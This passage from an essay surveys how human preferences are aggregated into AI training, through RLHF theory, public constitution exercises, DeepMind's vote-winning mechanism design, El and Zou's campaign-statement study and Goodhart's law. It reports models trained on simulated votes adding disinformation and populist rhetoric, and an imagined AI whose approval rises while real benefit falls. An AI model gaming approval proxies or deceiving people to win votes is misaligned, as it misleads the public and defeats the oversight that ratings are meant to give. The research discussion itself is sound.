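A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 3 means people could have been three times as well off on average. The results depend on a number *β* (beta), which measures how closely people's choices follow their utilities. When *β* is 5, someone who gets a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one 99 per cent of the time.

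Some distortion is unavoidable when each rater makes only one comparison. Let 20 of 100 raters get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while the other 80 get 0.1 from B and nothing from A. With *β* at 5, the 20 nearly always choose A. The 80 care so little that they choose A 38 per cent of the time. A's expected votes are

20 × 0.99 + 80 × 0.38 ≈ 50,

so the comparisons show a tie, although A's average utility is 0.20 and B's is 0.08. No method can find the better answer from these votes, because they are what a truly indifferent public would have produced.

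For large *β*, Gölz and colleagues prove these bounds:

| Method | Free to change its answers completely | Must stay close to the original LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per rater | At least about *β*/2 | At least about *β*/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About *β*/2 | About *β*/2 |
| RLHF | At least about *β*, at most a multiple of *β*² | Can grow exponentially with *β*, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

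*Nash learning from human feedback* trains the LLM without fitting a single score, so that raters would prefer its answers to those of any rival system at least half the time on average. When one answer beats every other head to head, as A does in the case of the dying father, the LLM always gives that answer. When majorities form a cycle, it varies its answer. If the 100 citizens who formed a cycle over medicine, jobs and security had trained such a system, it would recommend medicine 36 per cent of the time, jobs 30 per cent and security 34 per cent. A chatbot can do this because it answers the same question many times, but a ministry with one budget can't.

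The exponential bound for RLHF comes from an artificial case. Raters spend nearly all their time comparing other answers with a very popular one, which the trained LLM is then hardly allowed to use. It has to choose between two answers that raters seldom compared with each other and that the scores rank in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in the more natural case where the compared answers come from the same LLM that the trained one must stay close to. Their measure also adds up utilities across people, so anyone who shares Arrow's doubts about doing that will give the numbers less weight.

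The easiest improvement may be to ask each rater for two comparisons instead of one. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per rater can't distinguish indifferent people from deeply divided ones, but two can be enough, under certain assumptions, to reveal the mix of preferences in a population.

### The reply from practice

People like the results of RLHF even though it breaks so many conditions. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that this is because the usual theorems assume the wrong kind of data. Raters are expensive, so developers usually pay only one to judge each pair of answers, and each of those comparisons is recorded as 100 to 0. They prove that if one answer wins all its recorded comparisons, a reward model without limits on its scores will rank it first.

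When several people judge the same pair of answers, developers can get the same property by recording only which answer the majority preferred. The fitted model then follows *Copeland's rule*, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the dying father example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A, the majority's choice, ranks first.

The result for majority labels is convincing, and Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent projects label their data this way. But this method counts a 51–49 split the same as a 99–1 split. Ge and colleagues also showed that with the simplest reward models, no rule based only on majorities can always preserve a unanimous preference.

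The result for single raters is weaker than it seems. If one rater, drawn at random from the 100 for each pair, judges the answers about the father, B wins both its contests 40 per cent of the time and A wins both only 36 per cent of the time. In the remaining 24 per cent, the labels form a cycle. The reward model follows the labels, but the labels needn't match the majority. If it is trained on thousands of similar questions, answers like A will beat answers like B in about 60 per cent of the labels, and the outcome will again be close to the Borda count.

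### Who the raters are, and who instructs them

Even a perfect rule for combining preferences would count only the raters' preferences. Dai and Fleisig point out that raters may not represent the population, that each sees a tiny share of the possible answers, and that they often judge replies to hand-picked questions.

To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. Its 2022 paper reports that the contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Customers supplied many of the questions, and OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions. The example is too old to represent current practice, but it shows how many decisions come before anyone rates an answer.

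The choice of questions determines which topics raters vote on. If no question concerns religion or wages, the reward model's scores on those topics are extrapolated from what people liked elsewhere. Raters also follow written guidelines about how to judge the answers. A rater may prefer the blunt answer about the father but choose the gentle one because her instructions put kindness first. Hollender and Kraiczy recount that Anthropic asked raters to judge whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless. Its later method, Constitutional AI, uses a written list of principles to guide the comparisons. Whoever writes the list has more influence than any rater, which is why some companies have asked the public to help write it. Halpern and colleagues add that somebody must still use judgement when the principles conflict.

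Developers also decide how hard to push the LLM towards high scores. In theory, training multiplies the original chance of each answer by

exp(*strength* × *score*)

and then rescales so that the chances add up to 100 per cent. If the LLM was originally as likely to give A as B, a strength of 1 makes B about 1.4 times as likely as A. A strength of 10 makes it more than 20 times as likely. The raters haven't changed their minds, and 60 of them still prefer A. Halpern and colleagues call the extreme version of this *preference collapse*, in which the system keeps returning to a few favoured answers.

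The company has the final say, because it can discard raters' labels, add its own training data, or retrain the system after release. Raters have no vote on these decisions, and their role is more like that of employees following a style guide than that of voters.

### Whose values come out

Researchers usually test how closely models match public opinion by giving them questions from large opinion surveys and comparing their answers with people's. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used 259 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. The models matched opinion reasonably well in only a few countries. Asking the questions in a different language could shift the models' answers considerably towards those of a particular country.

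The pattern isn't simply that rich countries do well. *DiverValue-Bench* (2025) scored five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, on how well they matched the preferences of people born in different places:

| Country of birth | Range of scores across the five models (%) |
|---|---|
| Portugal | 82.9–94.9 |
| Indonesia | 72.5–98.0 |
| Brazil | 5.6–27.8 |
| Kenya | 0–44.4 |
| Honduras | 0–5.6 |

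Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall alignment. The lowest scores are less reliable because they come from countries with few people in the data. The scores for Brazil and Honduras are all consistent with multiples of one-eighteenth, which suggests very small samples.

Differences within countries matter too. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, found that models match some Europeans better than others depending on their education, income, occupation and religion. A person's country explained about as much of this variation as all the social characteristics in the study combined. A model could therefore match a country's average and still suit its graduates much better than its cleaners.

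The models may instead resemble nobody in particular. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared leading models with profiles of human values and found that most clustered near a profile outside the normal human range, at what it calls the "socially endorsed extreme". Closed models, whose developers keep them private, deviated from the human baseline by 87 per cent on average, and open ones by 43 per cent. We would expect roughly this result if raters reward the values people approve of in public more than the ones they live by.

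None of these surveys can separate the effect of raters from the effects of guidelines or the text the LLM first learned from. Survey answers also don't show how a model behaves when someone asks it for help with, say, a difficult landlord. But the surveys make it hard to defend the claim that today's models express the values of humanity as a whole.

### Keeping the disagreement

A single score hides whether people felt lukewarm about an answer or fought over it. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range where judgements conflict. They tested it on Anthropic data in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They then measured how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one when the user's prompt was a *jailbreak*,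 a trick to get round safety rules:

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer (%) | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both, with one score | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Both, with a range, judged by its low end | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Judging answers by the low end of their range nearly halved the failures with little downside. This works here because a harmful answer is bad by one of the two standards. On a political question, the same caution would mark down every answer that some group dislikes and make the system even blander. For such questions, the range is more useful as a warning to developers that they are about to settle a dispute.

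Other proposals preserve the disagreement in the answers users get. Halpern and colleagues describe systems with several reward models, one for each group or pattern of taste. Such a system could show a user a range of answers or give each answer in proportion to its support. A system can also learn each user's own preferences, which avoids the collective choice but may give people only answers that match what they already believe.

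Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, adds the problem of time. She asks us to imagine that researchers had built a powerful AI in 1956 and trained it on their own values. We would find it repressive now, and its wide use might have slowed the changes that make us think so. Her pipeline keeps individual people's preferences separate so that developers can replace them cheaply:

1. From many people's comparisons, it learns a small set of shared scoring components. Each person's reward model is a weighted sum of these, and according to research she cites, as few as ten comparisons can be enough to find a new person's weights.
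2. When a question comes in, the LLM writes several candidate answers. A "jury" of personal reward models ranks them, and a published voting rule picks the winner.
3. Years later, developers put a selection of the old questions to new people, work out their weights, and add them to the pool of jurors. The components stay the same, which saves most of the cost.

The voting rule is now an explicit choice. Freedman mainly uses *instant-runoff voting*, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices, because near-copies of an answer don't distort the result. She compares it with Copeland's rule, the Borda count and a simple count of first choices, and finds that both the rule and the make-up of the jury can change outcomes substantially. In the example of the dying father, answer A wins under every rule except the Borda count, which ordinary RLHF uses implicitly and which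 selects B.

Freedman's trial is a proof of concept with simulated people. In the sixteenth-century group, three-quarters are traditionalists who value authority and purity and count equality as a negative. In the twenty-first-century group, 70 per cent are progressives with nearly opposite priorities. Freedman wrote these profiles herself, so the trial can show that the method responds to change, but not that it would follow a real society's values.

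The pipeline also leaves some old decisions in place. The jury can choose only among answers the LLM wrote, and someone has to pick the jurors. The most important limit is that new people can only change the weights on existing components. A system from 1956 might well have had components for authority and fairness but probably none for online privacy, so a later jury could not have given privacy any weight. Developers would have had to notice the gap and repeat the expensive first step.

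## What happens when AI companies ask the public which values to build in?

Freedman's trial used simulated jurors, but Anthropic and OpenAI have asked real people about their systems' values several times since 2023. Each time, the company decided afterwards what to do with the answers.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In Constitutional AI, an LLM takes over part of the raters' job, and its list of principles is called a *constitution*. Anthropic had compiled its own list for its Claude models. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to try a list that came from the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

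1. A survey firm recruited 1,002 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. Its tools could not do the same for race. The team screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without the screening had produced poor data.
2. Participants voted on short statements on a modified version of Polis, which opened with 21 examples. They had to cast 30 votes before adding statements of their own. They submitted 1,127, and moderation left 275.
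3. The team ranked the statements by their support across the two opinion groups that the software found. It took statements from the top until it had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's constitution contained 95.
4. The team merged duplicates and turned each statement into an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
5. Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitution.

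After step 3, a principle that almost everyone supported had no more official weight than one that barely made the list. Moderators also removed suggestions that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". That was sensible for a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent that can send emails could report illegal activity, so today the suggestion would raise a question about what the system is for.

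The process required more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule. Each statement's score was the two groups' levels of support multiplied together, and the lowest score that got in was 0.723. A statement therefore needed about 85 per cent support in both groups, or at least 72 per cent in one if the other was unanimous. A statement with 95 per cent support in the larger group and 60 per cent in the smaller would have scored 0.57 and failed, even though over 80 per cent of all participants agreed with it. As a result, the constitution leaves out any value the groups really disagreed about.

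Participants disagreed little to begin with. On the team's polarisation index, which is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when agree and disagree votes are equal, the median statement scored 0.25, as it would if 80 per cent agreed, 5 per cent disagreed and the rest passed. But nobody had to give anything up. The DeepMind agents also agreed easily until they had a budget to divide. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, so a chatbot that should be both as truthful and as friendly as possible must still decide what to tell the woman whose father is dying.

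### What the public's text changed

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on adapting to people with disabilities. It also mostly described good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often described behaviour to avoid.

The two models performed about equally well on general tests:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
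|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use Elo ratings, based on which model's answers human raters preferred. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the last measure "harmlessness" in their text but "harmfulness" in their table, so it is unclear which model was rated safer.

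The models differed more clearly on a test of social bias. The test describes a situation without giving enough information to answer a question about it, then checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, with a comparatively large improvement for disability.

That model's answers to questions from US opinion surveys were also less like the public's. They matched those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the other model's did. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. If so, it was being impartial, as the participants had asked. This complicates the studies that judge a model's values by how closely its survey answers match people's, since people may not want a machine that shares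 their opinions. The same model was more forthcoming on questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists say it was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

Because the models differed only in their constitutions, the text very probably caused these differences. But Anthropic's staff could have written a line about disability themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the principles worked better because the public had chosen them. The team also didn't measure how closely the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated this. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* takes the public model's equal or better performance as pointing towards a more democratic kind of training. It is safer to conclude only that asking the public did no visible damage to the product,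 so a company can't easily cite such damage as a reason not to ask.

The experiment did not oblige Anthropic to use the result. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported adding a principle about respect for disability rights that came from this research. The research therefore affected a product that millions of people used, but Anthropic chose which principle to take.

### Ranking answers for OpenAI

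OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compared the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Around a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

Each participant saw 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers, explained their rankings, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer, all without reading the rules. OpenAI selected the requests. AI models wrote the four answers to each request, three of which were meant to represent different opinions about how best to respond.

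GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time, which is fairly high if agreement means putting two answers in the same order, since guessing would score 50 per cent. But OpenAI points out that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the rules. Some of the agreement may come from that training, and having the model rank the answers without the rules would show how much. The average also doesn't show where people disagreed with the rules. They did so mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which are the subjects on which a company has most reason to ask the public.

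OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that brought GPT-5's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed something the automated method missed, that participants would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect hint of suicide. But a researcher can't read the answers of a million people. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

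The proposals then went to internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the results, gives the main outcomes:

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic, party or politician | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of mass targeting |
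| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI had done more work on safeguards |

The adopted proposal clarified an existing rule. OpenAI says it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in its hierarchy, so participants had the most influence over wording and default behaviour and the least over the rules that override all others. They had no chance to say what the models should be for. Kitcher and Rose recommend nearly the opposite division of labour, in which the public sets the priorities and experts work out how to serve them.

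Still, OpenAI published its reasons for the refusals and released the data, which is more than many governments do after a consultation. The refusals also don't seem purely self-interested, since erotica would probably have sold well.

### Turning reasons into a score

Rankings show which answer people preferred, but not why. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons using criteria from the same study. For each request, participants had rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

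It comes in a full version, which keeps conflicting criteria, and a core version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to stick to economics, and others wanted it to discuss harm to women. The core version includes criteria for a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality, but doesn't show that participants disagreed.

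In the full version, each criterion that an answer satisfies contributes

*average rating* × (*number of people who rated it*)^(1/4)

to its score. The researchers then divide the total by the highest score an answer could get. Because of the fourth root, 16 raters count only twice as much as one. Suppose 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average rating of 5. It contributes 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant writes and rates at 10 also contributes 10, because nobody else saw it. One enthusiast can therefore count as much as 16 people who care moderately. Hitzig and colleagues don't claim that their formula is the best one, and they released the data partly so that others could try alternatives.

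They tested the scores on 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, who ranked newly written answers to 140 of the requests. A given person preferred the higher-scoring answer just over 60 per cent of the time. As with digital twins, the scores predicted the group better than its members, putting about 75 per cent of pairs in the same order as the average ranking of everyone who judged the request.

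A high score isn't always a reason to prefer an answer. One parent wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria, the chatbot should avoid expressing personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. It can't easily do both, and a parent from a conservative church might feel that the second criterion replaces the family's beliefs with the participants'. Many people would welcome that, but someone has to decide whether a chatbot should help parents pass on their own views or correct those views, and averaging the ratings hides that decision. Hitzig and colleagues present the dataset as a tool for finding and debating such conflicts, and say that the criteria are the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

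### Asking users and asking the public

Anthropic carried out two much larger exercises at the end of 2025. In December it invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview with a version of Claude, which asked a fixed set of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Other Claude-based tools sorted the answers into categories, and *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports the results. For the other exercise, Anthropic had the polling firm YouGov survey Americans, whether or not they used AI, and published the results as the first *Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026).

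| | Claude users | American public |
|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 80,508 in 159 countries | 51,993 aged 16 and over |
| Selection | Account holders who accepted an invitation | Members of an online panel, weighted to match the population |
| Question about hopes | What AI would do for you if you could wave a magic wand | Choose your top three from a list of 17 |
| Most common hope | Better or more meaningful work (18.8%) | Curing diseases (48%) |
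| Most common worry | Unreliable answers (26.7%) | Job loss (64%) |

We can learn very little about how users differ from everyone else by comparing these results, although users seem to want help at work and the public seems to want cures. Only 9.4 per cent of users mainly wanted AI to solve society's problems, a category that includes disease, poverty and climate change, while 48 per cent of the public chose cures. But users were asked "What would AI do for you?", which invites a personal answer, and each interview was assigned to only one category of hope. Members of the public could choose three items from a list. The two groups also came from different countries.

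The *Public Record* allows a fairer comparison because all its respondents answered the same questions. Among those who used AI at work every day, 54 per cent worried about job loss, compared with 70 per cent of those who didn't use AI at all. The daily users also worried less about becoming unable to think for themselves. Yet 74 per cent of people who used AI daily both at work and at home wanted the government to be involved in AI, close to the 71 per cent of all respondents. A company that listened only to its users would underestimate how worried people are, but would get the demand for government involvement about right. Anthropic suggests that experience with AI may reduce people's fears. People who fear AI may also avoid using it, and a single survey can't show which explanation is correct.

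These results are unfavourable to the industry, even though a company has an interest in how such a survey turns out. Only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed, compared with 20 per cent for the federal government and 43 per cent for independent experts. *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey for the nonpartisan Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), also found that opinion leaned negative, even among younger adults.

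This is the closest any of these exercises comes to the question facing a minister with a public AI programme to run. Medicine is the most popular hope and losing jobs the most common fear, but that doesn't show whether she should fund work on cures or on protecting jobs. Respondents could hope for cures and fear unemployment without deciding which mattered more, and they didn't learn what either programme would cost or achieve.

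It is also hard to show that either exercise led to a rule or a product. Anthropic says that measuring the public's hopes and concerns will help companies address them. It calls its recent policy proposals, which include mandatory safety testing, "relevant to these findings", but doesn't say that the findings changed the proposals.

### Who gets to refuse?

None of the processes the two companies described in 2026 required them to follow the outcome. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one input, and OpenAI says it has led to many changes.

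In *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024), Aviv Ovadya and colleagues grade arrangements like these by how much power the company has handed to a democratic process. At the lowest level, the company decides alone. Higher up, the public process first informs decisions, then makes binding ones, and eventually helps choose which questions it will decide. Everything Anthropic and OpenAI have done here belongs near the bottom, where the public informs a decision that the company makes. The scale is useful because it separates the quality of a consultation from its power. For example, interviewing 80,508 people in 70 languages does not give them any authority over the decision.

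OpenAI argues that it should keep the final say because participants judged one answer at a time, and some dangers don't show up in a single answer. A message urging retired nurses in one town to support a new hospital seems harmless, but a system that writes a different message for each of ten million voters could produce the kind of campaign Altman imagines for 2029. The company's reviewers also know things participants don't, such as how reliably a model can work out what a user intends.

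This is a good reason not to turn rankings directly into rules. It is a weaker reason for a permanent veto, since participants overlooked the danger partly because nobody had told them about it. OpenAI could brief a group on mass targeting, let its members question experts from both sides, and ask them again. The company accepts that people need more context and more time to deliberate before it makes larger changes. The argument is also stronger for some questions than for others. OpenAI is well placed to judge whether its age checks would keep erotica away from children, but its engineers have no special expertise in whether adults should be able to get it from a chatbot, which is a question about ends.

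The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that more participation is the right goal. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that many decisions about AI don't need a democratic mandate of their own, and that participation duplicates the work of existing institutions. It also takes time and money, which can create injustice, and participants may overlook moral problems. He would rather make the public bodies that already govern technology more democratic.

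His last two objections apply well to these exercises. A shift worker is less likely than a consultant to sit through a long interview with Claude, and people who rank single answers can miss what happens at scale. Anthropic's respondents also seem to lean towards his view. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47 per cent put legal liability for harm among their top three choices, and liability is a matter for legislatures and courts.

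The claim of duplication is less convincing for matters covered by a constitution or the Model Spec. Few laws govern how a chatbot should discuss abortion or what it should tell a child about religion, and many people would be alarmed if a government started writing such rules. Leaving these questions to existing institutions in practice leaves them to companies. Customers can switch to another chatbot, but there are few leading developers, and a chatbot's habits affect people who never use it. Law seems better for preventing serious harm, while a public process is more justified for deciding how a chatbot handles moral and political disagreement.

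Critics of consultation reply that advice without power is just market research. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on urban policy for the US government, made a similar argument in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), classing consultation as "tokenism" when nothing guaranteed that officials would act on what they heard. The comparison with market research is a little unfair to the disability principle and to OpenAI's published refusals, because market researchers don't usually explain to the public why a firm rejected its advice. But the critics are right that the participants lack power. OpenAI used its veto in 2025 to be more cautious than the participants, and they could do nothing if it later used the same veto to be less cautious.

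A company could give up part of its veto. For example, it could agree to adopt whatever a citizens' panel decides on a defined subject unless it publishes evidence of serious harm, and let independent experts judge that evidence. Anthropic's survey gives some support for using independent experts, since respondents trusted them nearly three times as much as they trusted AI companies.

From 2009, Facebook let users vote on some changes to the site's rules and promised to treat the result as binding if more than 30 per cent of active users took part. In November 2012 it proposed abolishing these votes. About 670,000 people voted on the proposal and 88 per cent of them objected, but the site had around a billion users, so turnout fell far short of the roughly 300 million required, and Facebook went ahead. A panel chosen by lot doesn't need millions of people to take part, but its authority would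 be just as fragile if the company could abolish it.

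## What happens when votes are the reward an AI is trained to win?

Facebook could abolish its users' votes because the company controlled whether they affected the product. A developer could give up that control by training an AI directly on the votes, so that it learns to do whatever wins them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes close to this, but its raters usually judge answers to other people's questions and don't have to live with the result.

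DeepMind tried the idea on the old political question of how people who create wealth together should share it. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to design a payout rule that the players of an investment game would vote for.

### Four players and a shared fund

In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive an equal, usually smaller, number. Everyone decides privately how many coins to keep and how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among the players. The researchers began with three rules that political philosophers would recognise:

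- **Strict equality** gives everyone the same share.
- **The libertarian rule** gives each player 1.6 times what she put in.
- **The liberal egalitarian rule** pays players according to the fraction of their own coins they put in, so someone who gives 2 coins out of 2 earns as much as someone who gives 10 out of 10.

Suppose the rich player has 10 coins, the other three have 2 each, and all four contribute everything. The fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6. The libertarian rule pays the rich player 16 and the others 3.2 each, while the other two rules pay everyone 6.4. Under those two rules, the rich player would be better off keeping his 10 coins. But if he does, the fund grows to only 9.6 coins and the others get at most 3.2 each. A popular rule therefore has to pay the poor majority more than the libertarian rule does while still giving the rich player a reason to contribute.

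### How the machine learned to win votes

Training took about ten million practice games, far too many for real people to play. Koster and colleagues therefore worked in stages:

1. They collected games from about 4,000 people and trained neural networks to imitate how those people contributed.
2. The simulated players played one game under the AI's rule and one under the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten every other hand-made rule in a simulated tournament. A formula gave each player's chance of voting for the AI's rule.
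3. The AI adjusted its rule to win more of these votes, 10,000 times over.
4. New groups of real people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, and then voted.

The formula for the simulated votes was

*chance of voting for the AI's rule* = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × *d*)).

*d* is a player's payout in each round divided by the coins she was given, summed over the whole game, minus the same total for the rival rule. If *d* is 0, she is equally likely to vote either way, and if it is 1, she votes for the AI's rule 80 per cent of the time. For *d* to reach 1, someone given 2 coins a round must receive 2 more coins over the game than under the rival rule, while someone given 10 coins a round must receive 10 more. Poor players' votes therefore take fewer extra coins to win, and there are three poor players for every rich one.

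The real votes helped decide which of two rules would govern a bonus round for the players. Each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's votes. Since every vote for a rule raised its chance, nobody had a reason to vote for the rule they liked less.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule (%) | Votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | 66.2 | 776 |
| Libertarian | 60.8 | 740 |
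| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5 | 1,744 |
| Human referees | 62.4 | 244 |

The liberal egalitarian rule was hard to beat. When the rich player had 10 coins and the others had 2, the AI's rule won 47.4 per cent of the votes against it, too close to half to tell which rule players preferred. The human referees were 61 former players who had about an hour's training and earned £2 for every vote they won. They didn't reward poor players enough for giving a large share of the little they had.

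The AI's rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one but stricter. It paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, and returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. The researchers had given the AI no memory of earlier rounds, partly so that people could inspect the rule and put it into words.

This is good evidence that a machine can find a rule people prefer after living under it. But the players didn't know whether a human or a machine had made the rule, and they had only a few pounds at stake. Koster and colleagues say their results don't support "AI government". They see the method as a way to develop policies, which elected representatives would then decide whether to adopt.

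### Why squeezing the rich player lost

The researchers also trained a version of the AI on simulated players that sought only to maximise their own return. When players started with unequal amounts, this version paid out mainly to the three poor players and neglected the rich one, which looks like a winning strategy because the poor players held three of the four votes.

In the example with 25.6 coins in the fund, a rule that gave everything to the poor players would pay them about 8.5 coins each. But the rich player would get nothing for his 10 coins and would stop contributing, and the poor players would be back to 3.2 each. With real people, too, the rich players soon stopped contributing and everyone was worse off, and 57.2 per cent of the 736 participants preferred the rule trained on imitations of human players. When everyone started with 10 coins, the two rules did equally well.

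The majority in this game couldn't exploit the minority for long, because the minority could withhold its money. Many minorities, such as people with a rare disease, can't put that kind of pressure on a government, so a health policy that neglected them might keep winning votes. Koster and colleagues warn that their method could favour a majority over a minority, as democracies sometimes do. They think the danger is smaller in their game, where the disadvantaged are the majority.

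Later versions changed how the machine learns and what it tries to achieve. *HCMD-zero* (2022) again rewarded rules for the votes they won, but didn't use hand-made rival rules. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that starts with a random rule. People play under it twice and vote for the game they preferred, and the researchers use models that imitate those people to train a better rule. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules that people had devised.

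In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour on a common pool resource problem*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) replaced votes as the AI's reward with the total amount players took home from a fund that could run dry. Players earned about 150 per cent more under the AI than under the best of three simple rules. The researchers then worked out a simpler rule that performed about as well as the AI and was more popular. Two rules can therefore deliver similar benefits but get different numbers of votes.

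### Training a campaigner on simulated voters

Players in the investment game voted based on payouts they had received, but in most elections people vote based on what candidates tell them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win this second kind of vote from simulated people.

El and Zou gave two small open models, Qwen and Llama, the biographies of 1,024 real candidates for the US Congress. Each model wrote two campaign statements per candidate. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 invented people, chose between the two statements, and the model learned from the one that most of the 20 preferred. In a second method, called "text feedback", the model also learned to predict the reasons these invented people gave. El and Zou then tested the models on another 1,024 candidates, using GPT-4o to check the statements for disinformation and for populist rhetoric, such as setting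 "the people" against a dangerous enemy.

Their summary reports that a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. But the gain in votes comes from one model and the other two figures from another:

| Model and training | Share of votes against the untrained model (%) | Statements with disinformation, before and after (%) | Populist statements, before and after (%) |
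|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning statements only | 52.4 | 5.7 → 7.0 | 26.7 → 30.0 |
| Qwen, with text feedback | 53.0 | 5.7 → 7.2 | 26.7 → 29.9 |
| Llama, winning statements only | 54.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 | 23.0 → 24.5 |
| Llama, with text feedback | 54.9 | 5.1 → 6.4 | 23.0 → 25.0 |

All four rows show a change in the same direction, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The increase of 22.3 per cent amounts to about one more false statement in every 80. A campaign that sent ten million personal messages would send about 127,000 more false ones.

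The result for disinformation depends on how the simulated voters are described. When El and Zou described them by age, sex, education and income instead of by life story, disinformation didn't change on average, while populist rhetoric rose by 19.3 per cent. El and Zou also tested only the sales pitches on people, not the election statements, and 56.2 per cent of people's choices favoured the trained model's pitch. But choices between two descriptions of a phone case are a poor guide to how people vote, because voters may hear from the other side or learn that a candidate lied. El and Zou also accept that populist rhetoric can reflect what people really feel, so counting it as harm is partly a value judgement.

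The two experiments suggest that it matters what voters know when they vote. In the investment game, the AI couldn't talk to the players, and they could judge it by the coins. In the simulated election, the voters had only the text, so the model wasn't penalised for false claims that sounded good. A ministry could copy the safer arrangement by letting people try a service before they rate it. But a country can't try a medical programme and a jobs programme for ten years each before voting between them.

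### When approval and benefit part

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Votes and approval ratings are proxies for what people want from a policy, and a proxy can work well until an AI strongly optimises for it.

Imagine an AI that searches for a health plan with the highest public approval. Each plan's approval is its real benefit plus an extra amount for superficial appeal, such as a good slogan. The longer the AI searches, the better it scores:

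| Best plan found after | Real benefit | Superficial appeal | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| 1 day | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| 1 week | 55 | 20 | 75 |
| 1 month | 20 | 70 | 90 |

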